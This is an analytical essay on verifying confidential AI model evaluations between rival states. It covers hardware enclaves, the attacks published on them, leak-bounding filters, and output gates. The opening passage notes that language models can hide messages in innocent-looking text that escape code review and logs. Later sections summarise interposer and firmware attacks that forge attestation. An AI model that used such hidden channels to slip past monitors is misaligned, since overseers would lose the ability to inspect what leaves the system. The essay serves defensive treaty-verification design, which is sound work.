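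Having to look innocent limits the sender. By Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter, 200 characters of believable English can hide about 200 bits, far fewer than the 1,314 bits the field could carry as gibberish. The proofs also assume the sender can imitate honest notes exactly, and a sender who imitates them poorly would leave statistical traces. Researchers have found that language models can hide information in text that looks ordinary to a reader.

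If both parties can read the code that writes the note, they should notice a loop that discards drafts until a hash matches, but they would not notice the same procedure in a language model's weights. A log would record only an ordinary sentence. Shiina and colleagues, who designed CORDE, rely on deterrence to address hidden encodings.

A reverse firewall for text could be a trusted program that paraphrases each note before it leaves. This should destroy messages hidden in the choice of words, much as re-randomising a signature destroys messages hidden in the choice of signature. However, no equation can check that two sentences mean the same thing, as one can check that a replacement signature is equally valid. The sender could also hide its message in the content, for example by choosing which of several real faults to mention first, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve that order.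 A fixed list of agreed sentences is cruder but safer, because choosing one of 20 sentences can convey at most about 4.3 bits, whatever the sender does.

### A number the parties can agree on

The claim that at most so many bits leave in each run is provable by counting the permitted records, whatever encoding a program uses.

Better verification tools won't make it possible to prove that those bits have no hidden meaning. Whether a score contains a message depends partly on what the recipient knows, and that isn't in the enclave. If a developer's new model refuses questions about a pathogen, the developer gets the same two scores whether it intended the refusals for safety or to learn about the test. The programs, records and proofs are also identical in both cases.

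So the parties need to decide how many leaked bits they can accept. Twelve monthly runs, each releasing a whole-number score and a verdict and tier determined by that score, could leak about 80 bits a year. That is too few to copy out a useful set of test questions, but enough to reduce a 128-bit key used all year to 2^48 possibilities, which a state could easily search. Any long-lived key in the enclave should therefore have 256 bits. Any useful score can leak a one-bit secret, so an evaluator who can't accept that risk has to leave out the questions that could reveal it.

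## Whether the hardware's report can be believed between states

A yearly limit of 80 bits covers only what passes through the filter. The limit holds only if the machine actually runs the filter and hides everything else. The parties' evidence that it does is an attestation report and the chip maker's account of its own chip. Suppose one country (the host) tests its own model in its own data centre, using questions supplied by a rival country (the visitor).

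If *confidentiality* fails, the host reads the questions out of the enclave's memory. The filter still runs, the score is still correct, and the visitor notices nothing. The harm comes later, when the host trains its next model on the questions or studies them to learn what the visitor knows about weapons.

If *integrity* fails, the report identifies the agreed code as running while the machine runs something else. The host can then write any score it likes. It will usually get the questions too, because the visitor hands over its key based on the report. A loss of confidentiality can also cause a loss of integrity, because a host that reads the chip's secret signing key can forge reports with it.

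### Attacks on the memory connection

Server chips encrypt an enclave's memory less strictly than Intel's older chips for personal computers did. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the need to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. On current servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext under the same key. The processor also can't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

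Since autumn 2025, researchers have published four attacks on this memory. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | access to data in Intel enclaves; hidden backdoors in AMD virtual machines |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | keys that sign attestation reports |
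| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys; other signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | the same three, with DDR5 memory | the memory of an Intel TDX virtual machine; a valid TDX report with a false measurement |

The Battering RAM attack needs a $50 device, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

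Researchers took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to sign reports for programs running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a graphics processor in another computer. In an evaluation, a host could show the visitor valid reports for both processors while the questions sat in unprotected memory. The August pilot also used Intel and Nvidia chips, so AVERI had to rely on Google's good faith, though nothing suggests that Google cheated.

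The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Its parts cost $159. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) copied a protected virtual machine's memory and then restored its original state, so the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. They also got a genuine chip to sign a false report that gave a machine they controlled the measurement of a trusted one. An optional, stronger TDX mode prevents the copying but not the false report.

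Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as ways to get access, but a state that hosts the test in its own building already has it.

The chip makers never promised to stop such attacks. Intel, AMD and Arm all called Battering RAM out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of server processors but doesn't change the company's position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. They advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", which a bank can reasonably do, but a state can't trust a cloud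 run by its rival.

### Attacks through software alone

A guard could stop someone from installing an interposer, but several recent attacks need only software that the host normally controls. AMD's design treats the motherboard's startup firmware as untrusted, so a malicious version should do no harm. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that such firmware could misdirect data inside the processor and leave a central protection improperly set up. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge reports. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a related attack with the same results.

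Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Anyone with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so installing updates doesn't help. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD can't change the affected startup code on chips already sold. Rivals should probably refuse to use Milan processors at all.

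*SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, affects confidentiality. It lets privileged software recover traces of a protected virtual machine's data from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

A genuine report can also mislead. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), this is because attestation checks the software but not the server's location. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

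### What remains of the proofs

The theorems about the filter assume that the hardware works. Each of these attacks makes that assumption false for a particular machine, but does not disprove the theorems.

| What the attacker can do | What still holds | What the parties lose |
|---|---|---|
| Read the enclave's memory | the filter releases only permitted records, computed by the agreed code | the limit on what the host learns |
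| Change the enclave's memory | the filter's code matches its specification | assurance that the released record is the one the filter checked |
| Forge a report | the agreed source code still produces the expected hash | evidence that the agreed program is running at all |

SKYFALL on its own causes the kind of damage in the top row, while the other attacks can cause at least one of the kinds in the lower rows. TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus, but the secrets it recovers include the key that signs reports. The 2017 proofs about SGX and Sanctum do not cover memory encryption, which TEE.fail exploits.

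### The sceptical case

Gloria Z argues that a treaty has to treat physical attacks as in scope, because the state under inspection holds the chips. Guards and locked cages deter a dishonest employee, but they don't deter the state that employs the guards.

The vendors' root keys are a separate problem, because whoever can certify a chip's key can produce a valid report for any program without having the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes one arrangement in which AMD manages the seeds from which cloud companies' signing keys are derived. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to believe that the US government had never obtained such a key or ordered a company to use one. The United States would worry more about interposers in a Chinese data centre, so any remedy has to address both concerns.

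Outsiders also can't check most of the design. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how Intel's chips detect bad settings like the ones they had exploited on AMD's, but the mechanism was proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a similar published attack on Intel is therefore weak evidence that its chips are safe. AMD had published nothing about how its Milan processors protect their root secret, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the protection. They found that the chip blocked reading of the relevant settings but did not properly block changes to them. Gloria Z notes that giving an auditor access to the factory would help only those who trust the auditor.

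*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. It rates physical inspection as deployable now, but enclave attestation good enough for AI governance as still needing research. One reason for the low rating was that enclaves could not span several graphics processors. That reason is out of date, since Pour Demain has run a protected model far too large for one processor, but the doubts about security remain.

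Ansari argues that states can take apart individual chips in a laboratory but not thousands of them, so the more serious threat is a backdoor added to every chip during design or manufacture. This is persuasive for a treaty that monitors whole data centres. But an evaluation might use a single server, and a state would gladly spend months on one chip if it could then read a rival's questions.

Ansari also proposes a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware. An attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as with nuclear inspections. This would work well for counting chips. It can't undo the theft of a secret, but a visitor that found a broken seal would at least know to replace its questions and distrust the score.

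Despite these objections, Gloria Z thinks the many security flaws can be fixed and expects AI to speed up the repairs. The essay identifies the vendors' control of the root keys as the biggest open question.

### Guarded sites and approved chips

The most common reply is to keep the machine where nobody can tamper with it and have the report prove it came from there. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, does this using each processor's unique identifier. An organisation signs a certificate for every processor at its guarded site. Anyone checking a report then confirms that the report's identifier matches a certified one, which adds about five milliseconds. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails this check, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a different identifier.

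TEE Anchor assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines. If the organisation is the host state, its certificate shows only that the host possesses the machine, which the visitor already knew. Two governments could instead each certify the same processors and accept a report only with both certificates. That would protect against a key stolen from any other chip, but not against a vendor that issued a false key for one of the certified chips, so China's main worry would remain.

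There would also need to be rules for revoking certificates. Sakurai's design lets an organisation revoke one quickly, without waiting for the vendor. If the system were used between rival states, a government that disliked a result could claim that the chip was compromised. Each side should therefore have to raise objections before the run, except when there is physical evidence of tampering.

Two certificates mean little unless both governments control access to the machine. At a jointly held site, possibly in a third country, guards from both countries would watch the door, and opening the server would require two keys. Both sides would approve the firmware and watch technicians install it, which would prevent attacks like Fabricked as long as the approved firmware was not itself malicious. They would know which machine was at the other end of the cable, so nobody could divert the connection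 to a different one. They could buy several identical servers from ordinary dealers, choose one at random to use and take another apart to inspect it, as nuclear inspectors do with their measuring equipment. That would make it hard to slip in a server that had been tampered with, but choosing at random would not avoid a backdoor in every chip of that model.

Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" when monitoring has to cover many workloads. A trusted room for one server is a much smaller undertaking, and seems feasible for two governments already willing to exchange evaluation results. The host's staff might still get a few minutes alone with the machine, which is long enough to install DDRop, so cameras and seals matter as much as the guards.

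### Two vendors' chips that must agree

Another reply is to run the agreed program on chips from two vendors and release a record only if both produce the same one. As Schnabl and colleagues warned, this makes the score more believable but the secrets less safe. If a rival has an independent 10% chance of being able to forge results on each chip, its chance of being able to forge both is 1%. But if both chips hold the secrets and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19%.

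The assumption of independence is also doubtful. TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both Intel and AMD, because the two companies chose similar memory encryption. Intel and AMD are also both American. A pair of chips would be more convincing if each government supplied one from a maker it trusted, and the designs shared as little as possible.

Different graphics processors round numbers slightly differently, so a large model might answer a few questions differently on each machine. Two uncorrupted machines could then report scores of 87 and 88. The parties could instead run the model on one machine and duplicate only the filter. Both filter chips would receive the same 500 grades and calculate the score in whole numbers, and their results would have to match exactly. The weights would stay on one machine, and a single corrupt filter couldn't alter the record. But if the model's machine sent both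 filters false grades, they couldn't detect it.

### Open security chips

Some engineers have begun publishing the designs of chips that handle keys and check startup code. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as established projects and notes that commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use some of these designs. With an open design, both governments could study the circuits that protect the signing key, and they might have noticed a setting that anyone could overwrite.

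The parties would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip they studied, which is easier for a small, simple chip than for a server processor. Each side could cut open randomly chosen samples and compare them with the design. The parties could also generate the chip's keys together at the joint site. A *physically unclonable function*, which derives a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations, might remove the need for a vendor to choose the key, but the technique still needs research before governments could rely on it.

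Even if a server has an open security chip, an interposer can still read the server's memory if the main processor encrypts it weakly. Chuang and colleagues think better encryption for large memories needs further research, and Sakurai doesn't think waiting for a hardware fix is realistic. A treaty would also depend on processor makers' product plans. Intel will phase out SGX after one more generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

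A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, puts a separate guard processor and the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets if someone opens it. Ansari reports that its designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guard processor, and that strong physical security could take several years. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for testing in under two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari warns that nobody has measured how much the guard processor would slow the AI chip if all the chip's traffic had to pass through it. Speed would hardly matter for a release filter, which handles only a few bytes per run. The filter could run on a small open chip that keeps everything in its internal memory, with no external memory connection to tap.

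### A gate outside the enclave

The parties could put such a chip outside the enclave, at the end of the only cable that leaves the machine, as an *output gate* that physically passes only the agreed bits.

Gloria Z observes that a network cable can't carry more data than its bandwidth allows, whatever the software does. Scher and Thiergart suggest a related limit for AI data centres, where a group of 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry a model's answers but not the traffic that a large shared training run needs. They expect this to require only small changes to existing technology and no access to the code, although inspectors would have to watch the machines.

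A slow cable alone would not protect test questions. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about four years, but copying out 500 questions of 600 characters each would take 40 minutes. The gate therefore has to count bits as well as slow them down.

In the version of the record where the verdict and tier follow from a whole-number score, only 101 records are possible. Seven wires, each on or off, can represent 128 values. The gate reads the wires once, rejects the 27 unused values, waits until the agreed time and sends the score. It then locks until both governments reset it. As with reverse firewalls, each government can build its own gate, and the two can be connected in series.

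Suppose the enclave fails completely. The host has forged the report, replaced the filter, and has a program inside that can read all the weights and questions. That program can still choose only one of 101 scores, or no score, so it can send at most 6.7 bits through the cable in each run. This limit depends on the gate and the walls around the machine, not on Intel's or AMD's design.

The gate can't show that the score is true, because a compromised machine could send 87 without testing the model. The parties would need other evidence, such as joint control of the machine and test runs on public models whose scores they already know. The gate also can't stop information from leaving by routes other than the cable. The room would need shielding against radio signals and a power supply that outsiders can't monitor. A hidden interposer could save the questions for someone to collect later,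 so the governments should destroy the machine after the last run or keep it locked up.

The gate also has to sign the record, since a compromised enclave could hide a message in its own signature. If the gate holds the signing key and receives only the score, it has no weights or questions to leak. The attestation report is much longer than the score, so the machine should send it over an ordinary connection before any secrets arrive. Technicians then disconnect that link, and the encrypted weights and questions go in over a line that carries data only inwards.

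Without joint control of the room, the gate protects only the host. A developer that hosts the test in its own building can put a gate on its own machine and be confident that the evaluator's code can't send out the weights, even if every enclave is broken. But the developer can also open the machine on the other side of the gate and read the evaluator's questions.
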